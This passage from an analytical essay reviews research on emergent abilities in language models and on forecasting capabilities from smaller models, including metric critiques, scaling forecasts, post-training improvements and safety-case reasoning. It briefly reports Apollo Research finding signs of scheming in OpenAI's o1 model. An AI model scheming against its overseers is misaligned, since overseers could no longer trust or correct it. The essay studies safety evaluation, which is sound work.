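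*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) solves the same formula for the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. If errors are constant and independent and the model doesn't correct itself, it succeeds half the time on tasks of log(0.5)/log(p) steps, where p is its per-step accuracy. That is about 14 steps at 0.95, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. When per-step accuracy is already close to 1, gains too small to notice on a short test multiply the length of task the model can finish. METR's time horizon measures much the same thing, in hours of human work instead of steps.

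Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored answers from existing models. They predicted how changing the metric would affect the scores of those answers, but they did not forecast any model's score before seeing it. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when. "So in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable," she said.

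### Wei's defence of exact match

Wei answered the metric argument in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, published on his website in 2023. He grants that some tasks that jump under exact match improve smoothly under another measure. His main reply, which Anderljung and colleagues also made, is that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 plus 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would not help test whether the model can add.

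Miranda, by contrast, favours partial credit for arithmetic. He told AIhub that schools give credit to a pupil who forgets to carry a one, because one mistake does not show that the pupil can't do maths. Partial credit is better for measuring whether a model is getting closer to an ability, while exact match is better for measuring whether the model is already useful.

For dangerous abilities, the choice of metric depends on the harm. If a weapon works only when every step of a procedure is right, a model that gets 90% of the steps right on its own may be close to harmless, and the danger could appear over a small range of improvement, as the table suggests. If a skilled person can repair the model's mistakes, a partially correct answer is already dangerous, and exact-match scoring would not show this. The number of attempts also matters. An attacker who can use a model to try a computer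 intrusion 500 times, with a 0.5% chance of success each time, has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, although the same model would probably score zero on a test with 100 attempts.

All-or-nothing scores can also mislead people about agents that nearly succeed. In 77% of the failed runs on long chains in the test by Wan and colleagues, excluding chains that no model passed, the models did the work correctly and went wrong only in delivering the final answer. A safety evaluator would want to know that before concluding that the agents could not do the job.

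Wei's second point was that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it let people predict the exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence of one. The 2022 paper had shown that loss improves in small models whose accuracy is still at chance, yet this had not enabled him and his co-authors to predict when accuracy would rise. Wei somewhat understated the evidence, since OpenAI had already forecast GPT-4's pass rate on most groups of programming problems from much smaller models. However, that success covered one kind of task, and he was right to call the general question open.

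He also argued that some jumps remain when the metric changes. When models transcribe words into the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself has a large kink, and on some other BIG-Bench tasks several partial-credit metrics rise sharply at the same model size. The second kind of example is less convincing than it looks, because some partial-credit metrics can also jump abruptly. BLEU, a common score for translations, rewards matching runs of up to four words. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that it gives zero to a perfect three-word translation, which contains no run of four. Berti and colleagues' example of emergence under a continuous metric has the same weakness, since it relies on a sudden rise in BLEU on French-to-English translation.

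The phonetic example is harder to dismiss because the loss curve itself bends, and the metric explanation only covers tasks where loss falls smoothly and scoring distorts it. Later training experiments found more transitions in continuous measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that metric choice explains some reported cases of emergence but not all.

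Wei also answered two objections to the graphs. Some critics had said that the jumps come from plotting model size on a logarithmic axis. He replotted one example on an ordinary axis, and accuracy still rose sharply between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Others had said that any curve would look continuous with enough model sizes, since one extra parameter can hardly take a model from guessing to 90%. Wei accepted this in theory, but replied that developers do not train models at such fine intervals, and that extending the flat part of a curve would still not predict the rise. He is right if that part is truly flat, but if it only looks flat because the test had too few questions, adding more could reveal a slope that someone can extend. This is probably the most useful practical lesson in Schaeffer and colleagues' paper.

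### How people read the result

The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023, one of the main machine-learning conferences. By then, many people had met a simpler version of its argument. On 8 May 2023, ten days after the paper first appeared online, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) published Katharine Miller's article *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*. It begins with the fear that a larger model might turn out to be "a completely unpredictable and potentially malevolent actor", and mentions the open letter that had called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. Miller then reports Schaeffer's view that people could perhaps set that particular concern aside. Under a heading saying that artificial general intelligence would be foreseeable, she quotes him as saying that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

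The evidence did not support so much reassurance, because it came from arithmetic, a benchmark of miscellaneous tasks and some small image networks, and included no test of a dangerous ability or forecast of a future model. Whether a model is malevolent is a separate matter from how its scores rise. Miller's article also said that 25 of 29 metrics showed no emergence, but the paper has 39 metrics. The article wrongly described improvement under those 25 as linear growth with model size. In the paper, a "linear" metric is roughly proportional to the error rate per token, which follows a curve as model size increases.

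Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at Anthropic, accepted part of the argument. He praised how the paper broke multistep tasks into their components, but told Quanta Magazine that "we can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage". He said that discontinuities remain even in one-step predictions and under continuous metrics, and he hoped the debate would lead to a science of prediction for language models.

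In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one participant defended the new metrics as natural, arguing that anyone might want to give credit for nearly right answers. The participant expected the metrics to keep showing gradual progress on most benchmarks, which is a testable claim. About two and a half years after the paper appeared, a critic replied by asking what the metrics had successfully predicted since. By then, Schaeffer had worked with other colleagues on a related problem, studying in 2024 why scores on multiple-choice tests are so hard to forecast.

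## Training experiments on whether abilities can be predicted from smaller models

Re-scoring old answers can show that performance improved gradually despite an apparent jump, but not that anyone could have forecast the jump. To test a forecasting method, researchers fit a curve to the results of small models, extend it to a larger model, and compare the prediction with that model's results, which they had set aside. The forecast depends heavily on whether the small models sometimes succeed at the task. If they all score at chance, the curve is flat and researchers can't tell from it where scores will start to rise.

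### A threshold in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets at regular points during training. They plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size, because a small model trained on a lot of text can score higher than a large one trained on little. For each dataset, the results from all three models fell on a single curve.

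On eight datasets, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

Du and colleagues re-scored the two exams with continuous metrics to find out whether the original scoring had caused the bend, and the bend remained. The metrics were the probability the model gave to the right option and the Brier score, which for four options adds up the squared errors on all of them. The Brier score improved a little before the threshold, but this need not mean the models had learned any answers, because a model can improve its score just by losing unfounded confidence. A model that puts 70% on an option picked at random and 10% on each of the others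 averages 1.02, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75 without knowing anything. Du and colleagues' models did no better than 0.75 until they reached the threshold.

This is good evidence against the view that the choice of metric alone explains the exam results. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found a similar bend in a probability-based metric on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, using different models. The maths result is weaker evidence because Du and colleagues scored those problems only by exact match, which can make steady progress on multistep answers look flat.

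The experiment also gives little support to the claim that abilities appear sharply, since scores rose gradually once loss had passed the threshold, but it does support the claim that they can't be predicted from smaller models. Du and colleagues trained 28 further models with up to 6 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens of text, and these stayed close to chance on the same four datasets. Someone with only those 28 models could not have predicted how much further loss had to fall before scores began to rise.

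In principle, the threshold can be turned into a forecast. If loss follows

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size removes, and an ability appears at loss η, then it appears in models with more than N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters. The trouble is that Du and colleagues learned η from models that had already passed it. Their figure of 2.2 also applies only to their own training text and their way of splitting it into tokens. Loss is a much poorer guide across models that different teams have trained, which is a caution for anyone comparing companies' loss figures. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 models by their loss on general web text and compared that with their ranking on hard reasoning tests. The average correlation was only 0.36.

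### Sudden changes during one training run

Researchers can also save copies of a single model as it learns, which shows changes in more detail than comparing finished models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes experiments by Olsson and colleagues (2022) on in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text. They measured it as the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference changed abruptly, while overall loss showed only a small bump. In the same period the models formed induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

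All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this change, because the measure is a difference between two losses. Olsson and colleagues also tested the cause by modifying the models' design so that induction heads could form more easily. Single-layer models, which otherwise never learn to use context this way, then learned to do it, and deeper models learned it earlier.

Overall loss may fall smoothly because a model learns many small skills at different times, and the separate jumps average out into a smooth curve. If so, particular skills, including dangerous ones, could still change suddenly while overall loss falls smoothly.

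Sometimes a network changes gradually inside before its test performance improves suddenly. A small network learning modular arithmetic may memorise its training examples, fail on new ones for a long time, and then quite quickly start getting them right. Researchers worked out the method the finished network uses, then examined copies saved during training and found the method forming gradually while the test score was still flat. Evaluators would like such a signal for dangerous abilities, but the researchers needed the finished network to know what to look for. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nearly all evidence for early warnings of this kind is retrospective, and forecasting of safety-relevant transitions remains underdeveloped.

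### Measuring very low success rates

In 2023, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. This showed how much can be predicted when small models sometimes succeed. OpenAI noted that performance on an individual problem occasionally gets worse as models grow.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach to problems that small models almost never solve. Its method, PassUntil, has a model keep trying a problem until it has succeeded r times, and estimates its success rate as r divided by the number of attempts. These estimates can distinguish a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries from one that succeeds once in 10,000, which gives forecasters a trend they can extrapolate.

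The method requires many attempts. Hu and colleagues set r at 1 or 2 to save computation, which makes the estimate for any one problem rough. The method also does not suit multiple-choice tests, where a model that knows nothing still succeeds on a quarter of its attempts. For long tasks, it becomes prohibitively expensive. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, put the cost of one attempt by a leading model at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated computer intrusion at $3,000 to $5,000. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would cost $3 million to $5 million, though small models are cheaper to run.

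### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined each step in calculating a multiple-choice score. The table shows these steps for one four-option question and two invented models.

| Step | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option, among everything the model could write | 0.02 | 0.04 |
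| Loss on the right option | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Probabilities of the three wrong options | 0.010, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.050, 0.005, 0.005 |
| Right option's share of the four | 50% | 40% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Grade | 1 | 0 |

The larger model assigns the right answer twice as much probability as the smaller one does, which is the kind of improvement scaling laws describe. It still gets the question wrong because the probability of one wrong option rose even more.

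Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each step in scoring a multiple-choice answer weakens the correlation between score and training computation. Using five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters, they calculated this correlation for each question. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right option. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities doesn't change the ranking of models, so it doesn't affect rank correlations. Dividing the right option's probability by the total for all four options cut the share of questions above 0.75 to 40%. Using the Brier score made little further difference, but grading each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation again. Other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

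Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging over many questions does not solve the problem of predicting accuracy. A shift of probability from one wrong option to another affects whether the model answers correctly only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer, so the shifts do not cancel out. To forecast accuracy, a developer would have to forecast the probability of each wrong option on each question. These probabilities varied by many orders of magnitude, even for the same probability on the right option. Schaeffer and colleagues saw some hope for such forecasts because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but they left the forecasting to future work.

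The three researchers who wrote the 2023 metric critique also worked on this paper. In it they describe predicting specific abilities as an unsolved problem, and they report that the Brier score, which they used in 2023 to make jumps disappear, does not restore predictability. The two papers are compatible, because a smooth curve can still be hard to forecast. But it is hard to cite the critique as proof that developers will be able to predict abilities when the same researchers called such forecasts elusive a year later.

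In their 2024 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues measured correlations on single questions but made no forecasts, so they explained why forecasting is hard without measuring how large forecast errors are.

### Forecasting from models that are still guessing

Snell and colleagues worked on the case that matters most for unpredictability, in which every available model is at chance. They found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear at a higher loss, and therefore in a weaker model. More fine-tuning data moves the point further. They fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, located the bend for each amount, and extended the trend back to almost no data, which corresponds to ordinary prompting with a few examples. Their formulas are

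score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. B is the score from guessing, A is the slope after the bend, and k, α and C are fitted constants.

They fitted these curves to saved copies of an open model with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss at the bend was within 0.1 of the actual value. They then withheld the stronger copies to test how early the method would work. On MMLU, it could predict the bend a factor of 4.3 ahead in training computation. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on a test of grammatical judgement and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

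Snell and colleagues acknowledged that this falls far short of the thousandfold lead that OpenAI had achieved on problems small models could sometimes solve. The margin of 0.1 is also looser than it sounds, because at hundreds of billions of parameters a small error in loss means a large error in model size. They applied the method to LLaMA 2, Meta's model family, on a hard set of programming problems, and estimated that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. They translated this into about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the forecast, because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

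The method is awkward to use for dangerous abilities because an evaluator would need examples of the task, probably several hundred, and would have to train models to be better at it.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores since 2025

By late 2025, researchers were measuring forecast errors on much larger sets of models. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted accuracy directly to training computation, without using loss. Their curve was nearly the same as the one OpenAI had used for GPT-4, with an adjustment for guessing on multiple-choice tests. For example, if each tenfold increase in computation halves the negative logarithm of accuracy, four such increases raise accuracy from 1% to 10%, 32%, 56% and then 75%.

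Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve to their smaller runs and forecast larger ones that used up to 6.7 times as much computation. Over 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2 percentage points and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K. On the six multiple-choice benchmarks, the error ranged from 0.5 to 3 points. This suggests that Schaeffer and colleagues were too pessimistic about averages, at least for forecasts a short way ahead. But Krajewski and colleagues left out every run that scored within 5 points of guessing, because those results were too noisy to fit. A 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues, cited by Patel and colleagues, found that only a minority of such curves extrapolate reliably.

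A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the previous ones. Patel and colleagues looked for this partial progress by running expert solutions through the model and recording statistics such as how often the expert's next token was among the five the model rated most likely. From these statistics they built 80 proxy metrics, and they chose one for each benchmark by testing how well it extrapolated within the early part of training. Using the first 80,000 steps of a 7-billion-parameter model's training, they forecast its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training.

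Forecasts from the proxies had an average error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computation. The proxies gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, so their advantage comes mostly from avoiding large errors. The result covers only one training run at one model size. Patel and colleagues did not forecast accuracy on hard reasoning tests, where small models are most likely to score near chance.

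Van Adrichem and colleagues have gone furthest with models that score near zero. They give the models hints. A model may see part of a worked solution, or a stronger model that has the solution may influence its choice of each token. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that fail almost completely without it. A given increase in help is also worth roughly a fixed multiple of training computation. This allows one formula to cover both:

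accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of training computation, H is the level of help, and σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. F is the score of models that make no progress, L and A are the curve's lower and upper limits, and the β values are fitted constants. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a model without help.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on Delphi, a series of open models trained the same way with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. Models below 10^22 FLOPs solve at most about 2% of GSM8K problems, and the largest solves 25.9%. Using only models trained with up to 10^20 FLOPs, a thousandth of the largest model's computation, they forecast its score to within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores missed by 13 points, and by 12 when models of up to 10^22 FLOPs were included. Ordinary curves did even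 worse with other model families and harder tests. One predicted a score of nearly 100% on competition maths for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a flat row of near-zero scores can conceal a usable trend. It does far more than re-scoring did to weaken the claim that abilities can't be predicted from smaller models, because the researchers forecast the original exact-match score. But the thousandfold result relied on a stronger model as helper and on several training runs at most sizes. With only one run at most sizes, the average error over different sets of small models rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The simpler forms of help, which show the model part of the solution, gave large errors when used alone to forecast more than tenfold ahead, and worked well only when the researchers averaged two of them.

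Developers also keep finding better ways to train a model after pretraining, and a forecast from a fixed series of models cannot account for these. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results from thousands of open models and estimated, for each amount of pretraining computation, the score that 98% of finished models stay below. They fitted this boundary to the models of one period and checked it against those of the next, within the same range of computation. This tested predictions a few months ahead, but not predictions for models trained with more computation.

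On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the line stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. On hard maths problems, the line kept moving up. Zhang and colleagues also found that models that had only been pretrained were close to the line on tests of knowledge but far below it on maths and on following instructions. If dangerous abilities behave similarly, pretraining compute should predict what a model knows about pathogens better than it predicts how well the model can plan an intrusion.

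### What an evaluator can promise

The table lists the forecasts of larger or more fully trained models for which researchers have published both a lead and a measure of accuracy.

| Forecast | What the weaker models could do | Tasks | Lead in computation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Solve each problem at least occasionally | Python programming | 1,000 times | Small for most groups of problems |
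| Snell and colleagues, 2024 | Nothing better than guessing | Exams, school maths, common sense, grammar | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Up to 0.1 in the loss at which the ability appears |
| Krajewski and colleagues, 2025 | Beat guessing by at least 5 points | 12 general benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times | 2 points on average, 5.6 at worst |
| Patel and colleagues, 2026 | Whatever the same model could do early in training | Ten multiple-choice benchmarks | 18 times | 2.4 points on average, 6.9 at worst |
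| Van Adrichem and colleagues, 2026 | Almost nothing without help | School maths | 1,000 times | Under 3 points |

An evaluator with a series of smaller models, all trained in the same way and all clearly better than guessing, could reasonably promise to predict a standard benchmark score to within a few points for a model with about six times the computation. If the small models score near zero, the evaluator could try hints, but should promise less, since the thousandfold result comes from one series of models and one benchmark. In either case, the evaluator could promise little about a model whose developer changes the training method or adds new tools. Real forecasts will probably also be somewhat worse than the published ones, because all of these researchers except OpenAI tested their methods on models that already existed. OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training.

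An error of 3 percentage points is minor for a model expected to get 26% of maths problems right, but it matters far more for a dangerous task that an attacker can attempt repeatedly. Over 50 independent attempts, a success rate of 4% instead of 1% raises the chance of at least one success from about 40% to 87%.

None of the forecasts in the table concerns a dangerous task. Van Adrichem and colleagues say they did not try hints on safety evaluations, though they consider this especially worthwhile. They suggest starting an AI agent partway through a successful attempt and letting it finish. This requires a successful attempt, and for some dangerous tasks none exists or should exist. The closest work on harmful behaviour that *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes is by Jones and colleagues (2025), who forecast rare failures, such as a model helping with dangerous chemical synthesis.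 They extrapolated from a small sample of queries to as many as a thousand times more. Their method estimates how often an existing model will fail once many people use it, not what a larger model will be able to do.

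## How safety researchers restated the unpredictability claim

By 2026 researchers could forecast some benchmark scores well, but nobody had published a forecast for a dangerous task, so safety researchers could still say they didn't know which dangerous abilities the next model would have. In their technical papers, though, they relied less on the claim that abilities jump with scale and more on other reasons a new ability might surprise a developer. They gave most of these reasons between December 2023 and April 2025, and OpenAI later added one based on its record of pretraining loss.

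### Smooth metrics found afterwards

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. The researchers accept that measurement may explain many of the dramatic jumps in ability reported in the literature. But for general abilities, they write, "we ultimately care about the nonlinear metric, not its linear cousin", meaning the all-or-nothing score rather than the partial-credit one. They add that researchers may find the smooth metric only in hindsight, by seeing a jump and then looking for a measure that removes it.

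DeepMind's restatement keeps the claim that smaller models do not show what larger ones will be able to do, but leaves open whether anything sudden happens inside the model. Wei had already made much the same reply in 2023, as had Anderljung and colleagues.

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) argued in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that answering the unpredictability claim requires finding, in advance, a measure that changes smoothly and tracks the ability people care about. They called the evidence from Schaeffer and colleagues on this point anecdotal.

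The objection that smooth measures are found only in hindsight has since weakened, and it is no longer fair for school maths and multiple-choice exams. OpenAI chose its measure before GPT-4 finished training. Patel and colleagues picked their proxies using only the early part of a training run, and van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the all-or-nothing score itself from models that scored near zero. But nobody has shown a measure that meets both of Anwar and colleagues' conditions when the task is planning a computer intrusion or a biological attack.

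### Skills that multiply

Anwar and colleagues also describe how gradual learning can produce sudden improvement. If an ability is made up of several skills that each improve smoothly, its curve "will look emergent due to a multiplicative dependence" on them. They credit this result to 2023 papers by Arora and Goyal and by Okawa and colleagues.

The arithmetic is the same as in the metric critique, with skills in place of tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues attributed the multiplication to the grading rule, which a researcher can change, but here it arises because the task itself requires every skill.

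This version still supports the claim of sharpness, at least for the whole task, but its support for unpredictability is much weaker. Anwar and colleagues say that researchers could accurately forecast the combined ability if they had a valid list of the skills it requires and each skill improved predictably. For many abilities, though, nobody has such a list.

A wrong list of skills can make the forecast too high or too low. Suppose an evaluator lists five skills that the model performs correctly 90% of the time and forecasts 59% success, but overlooks a sixth that it performs correctly only 10% of the time. The true figure is 6%, so the developer has been too cautious. If the evaluator instead includes the sixth skill and forecasts 6%, but a human user can do that part without help, the true figure is 59%. This second error is the dangerous one, and it seems quite likely in cases of misuse,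 where the model works with a person who already has some of the relevant knowledge.

In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025), who works at Apollo Research, proposes that developers test for "precursory capabilities", the component skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. Standards bodies would agree on a list of these skills and update it. Developers would treat the skills as warning thresholds before the final one and use them for rough forecasting.

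Testing for the components of a dangerous ability would give developers something to measure while models still score zero on the full ability. But developers would need to know which components are necessary, and finding one in a model would show that danger is closer without showing how close. The paper's example is a sketch for scheming, so most of the lists of components would still have to be written.

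### Improvement after training

The argument that models can improve after training does not depend on any claim about scaling curves. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023) reviewed techniques that raise a trained model's performance, such as better prompts, tools, and programs that run the model as an agent. It concluded that "measurements of a model's dangerous capabilities should be treated as a lower bound".

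Davidson and colleagues compared techniques by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation a model would need to perform as well without the technique. For example, GPT-3.5 running inside an agent program beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a set of programming problems. They estimated that GPT-4 was trained with ten times as much computation as GPT-3.5, so the gain was more than 10.

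| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| Putting solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tasks, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Teaching the model to use a web browser | Over 13 on one question-answering benchmark | 0.01% | Unchanged |
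| Teaching it to use a calculator, search and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Running it in an agent program that searches through attempts | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Using a second model to choose among 100 answers | Over 26 on maths | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on maths | 10% | Unchanged |

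Most of the estimated gains were above 5. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. At that rate, a gain of 5 equals about 14 months of growth, and a gain of 20 about 26 months, on the tasks where the technique helps.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their individual numbers are unreliable. They ran no experiments and took results from other papers, whose authors had a reason to choose benchmarks that made their technique look good. Some of the models compared had not been trained efficiently for their size. When Davidson and colleagues checked step-by-step prompting on newer models, they found smaller gains. A very high figure can also mean that extra training computation hardly helps on that benchmark. One of their formulas gave a gain of 1.2 million on a maths test, mostly because the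 formula did not work properly there.

These gains are also hard to use for predicting future surprises, because a test result already includes the gain from any technique the evaluators have adopted. The table therefore shows how far a careless test in 2023 could fall short of a careful one. The gap between a careful test and what users will achieve a year later depends on techniques that nobody has invented yet. Davidson and colleagues expected new techniques to keep appearing, but did not know how much they would add or whether several gains on the same task would multiply, though they suspected diminishing returns.

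Even so, I think this is the best supported of the restatements.

The gains did occur, some of them in a dangerous field. Shah and colleagues cite Glazunov and Brand (2024), who used tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques to raise a model's results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. On this argument, capabilities can still surprise forecasters, because someone may find a new technique after the test. They also remain unpredictable from smaller models, because many techniques help only once a model is large enough. Shevlane and colleagues had already given later improvement as a reason for testing, and Davidson and colleagues added an estimate of its size.

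### Abilities outside the tests

A forecast or a test covers only what somebody thought to measure. Clymer and colleagues wrote in *Safety Cases* (March 2024) that "Red teams will inevitably miss threat vectors." A red team is a group that tries to make a system cause harm, and a threat vector is a route by which it could. This claim is about people, so it still involves forecaster surprise but doesn't depend on the other two.

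Pistillo gives the example of scheming, which OpenAI's safety framework of December 2023 did not cover. Apollo Research later tested the company's o1 model for scheming and reported signs of it. The case shows that a company's official list can omit an ability that other researchers are already looking for.

The argument is hard to refute because no number of tests can show that a model has no undiscovered abilities. But a fixed set of tests would miss an unexpected ability, so the argument supports searching widely and monitoring models after release more than it supports the usual tests. Clymer and colleagues suggest that independent experts write a "risk case" against each system, which regulators would read alongside the developer's case for its safety. Shah and colleagues expect users to collectively discover abilities that a company has overlooked. Those discoveries help only while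 the company can still withdraw the model or restrict access.

More recently, *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns of a widening gap between what models do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and says that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. In this version of the worry, the uncertainty is about how the model works rather than how it will score on tests.

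### Approximate continuity

Although Shah and colleagues have doubts about forecasting, they also assume what they call approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capabilities improve fairly smoothly and predictably as computation, data and research effort increase, without large jumps relative to those inputs. This assumption doesn't limit how fast capabilities improve in calendar time. If AI systems start doing much of the research, capabilities could improve very quickly without violating it, because research effort would have risen too.

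The researchers can accept an unexpected jump in ability if it does not take a model from incapable to reliable in one step, if such jumps are rare enough to deal with at reasonable expense, and if it affects only a narrow ability. When the ability is narrow, they expect the model's other weaknesses to stop it from completing a harmful plan.

Part of their evidence comes from Grace and colleagues, who searched history for sudden progress in technologies that people were working hard to improve. They found several jumps equal to more than a century of earlier progress on some measure, but judged such jumps rare. Shah and colleagues suggest that they are rare because large research efforts divide into many subproblems, and after a breakthrough on one, the others still limit overall progress.

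The rest of the evidence comes from language models. Owen (2024) predicted scores on broad benchmarks for models with ten times the computation, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted an average over 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computation. Shah and colleagues say that most reported jumps on single tasks were no larger than 50 points. They found only a few jumps from the level of guessing to above 90%, and their two examples each involved roughly a tenfold increase in computation or more.

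This is decent evidence about averages but weaker evidence about any particular dangerous ability. Owen also found that individual tasks are often unpredictable even when the overall score is predictable. An error of 20 points is also large, because a forecast of 40% would be compatible with anything from 20% to 60%.

The reassurance about narrow jumps also holds only if the model lacks several of the skills a harmful task needs. Suppose a task needs five skills and a model already performs each of four with 90% success. If the fifth improves from 5% to 80%, success on the whole task rises from 3% to 52%. An attacker who can try repeatedly also doesn't need a reliable model.

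Shah and colleagues name several developments that would break the assumption. A new paradigm of AI development could have its own rate of progress, and they say they would then have to reconsider their whole approach. A new training method within the current paradigm could also produce a jump, which they think unlikely but do not rule out. They are also concerned that outsiders could discover an elicitation method that works through ordinary public access and greatly improves models already in use, giving many people abilities that no one has tested for safety.

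"Research effort" is hard to measure, so after almost any jump, someone could say that researchers had put in more effort or had a better idea, and that the inputs had therefore jumped too. The assumption is much easier to test if it refers only to computation.

Approximate continuity matters for testing because a developer cannot test constantly. A test result from March is informative about the June model only if little can change in between. If abilities could leap at any moment, a developer would need enormous safety margins, and Shah and colleagues say that in the extreme it would become impractical to protect against every possible increase. If abilities improve gradually, a developer can extend the trend to estimate when a model will reach a threshold, and prepare safeguards before then.

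In 2022, safety researchers treated sudden jumps in capability as a reason to test models. By 2025, DeepMind was treating the absence of such jumps as the reason that test results could be trusted for a while. These positions are less opposed than they sound, because testing is worthwhile only if developers are unsure what a model can do, and the results are useful for planning only if the next model is not too different. But continuous progress favours testing at intervals with a safety margin, rather than testing every model as unpredictable jumps would suggest.

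Shah and colleagues say a developer can set this margin, or safety buffer, in either effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) or months. Their continuity assumption supports only the first, because it allows progress to accelerate in calendar time. A six-month buffer could therefore become much too small without any discontinuous jump.

### Arguing that a model cannot do it

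Developers use these margins in safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The simplest kind is an inability argument, which says that the model could not cause the harm even without restrictions. Clymer and colleagues base this argument on the usual stand-in tasks. A red team must choose the tasks so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan. The developer shows that the model fails them even after fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if it existed. The developer must also argue that the red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the people it is imitating.

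The argument must also show that the model will keep failing while it is in use, not just on the day of the test. Clymer and colleagues offer two ways to support this claim. Developers can keep monitoring the model, which works only if nobody has stolen or published it, or they can forecast its abilities and show a comfortable margin. To measure how far the model is from completing the full dangerous task, Clymer and colleagues recommend testing it on parts of the task and on easier versions. This is a form of partial credit, and it works best if abilities improve gradually.

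In terms of effective compute, a developer who tests at intervals needs

growth between tests × gain from new techniques × allowance for error < distance to danger

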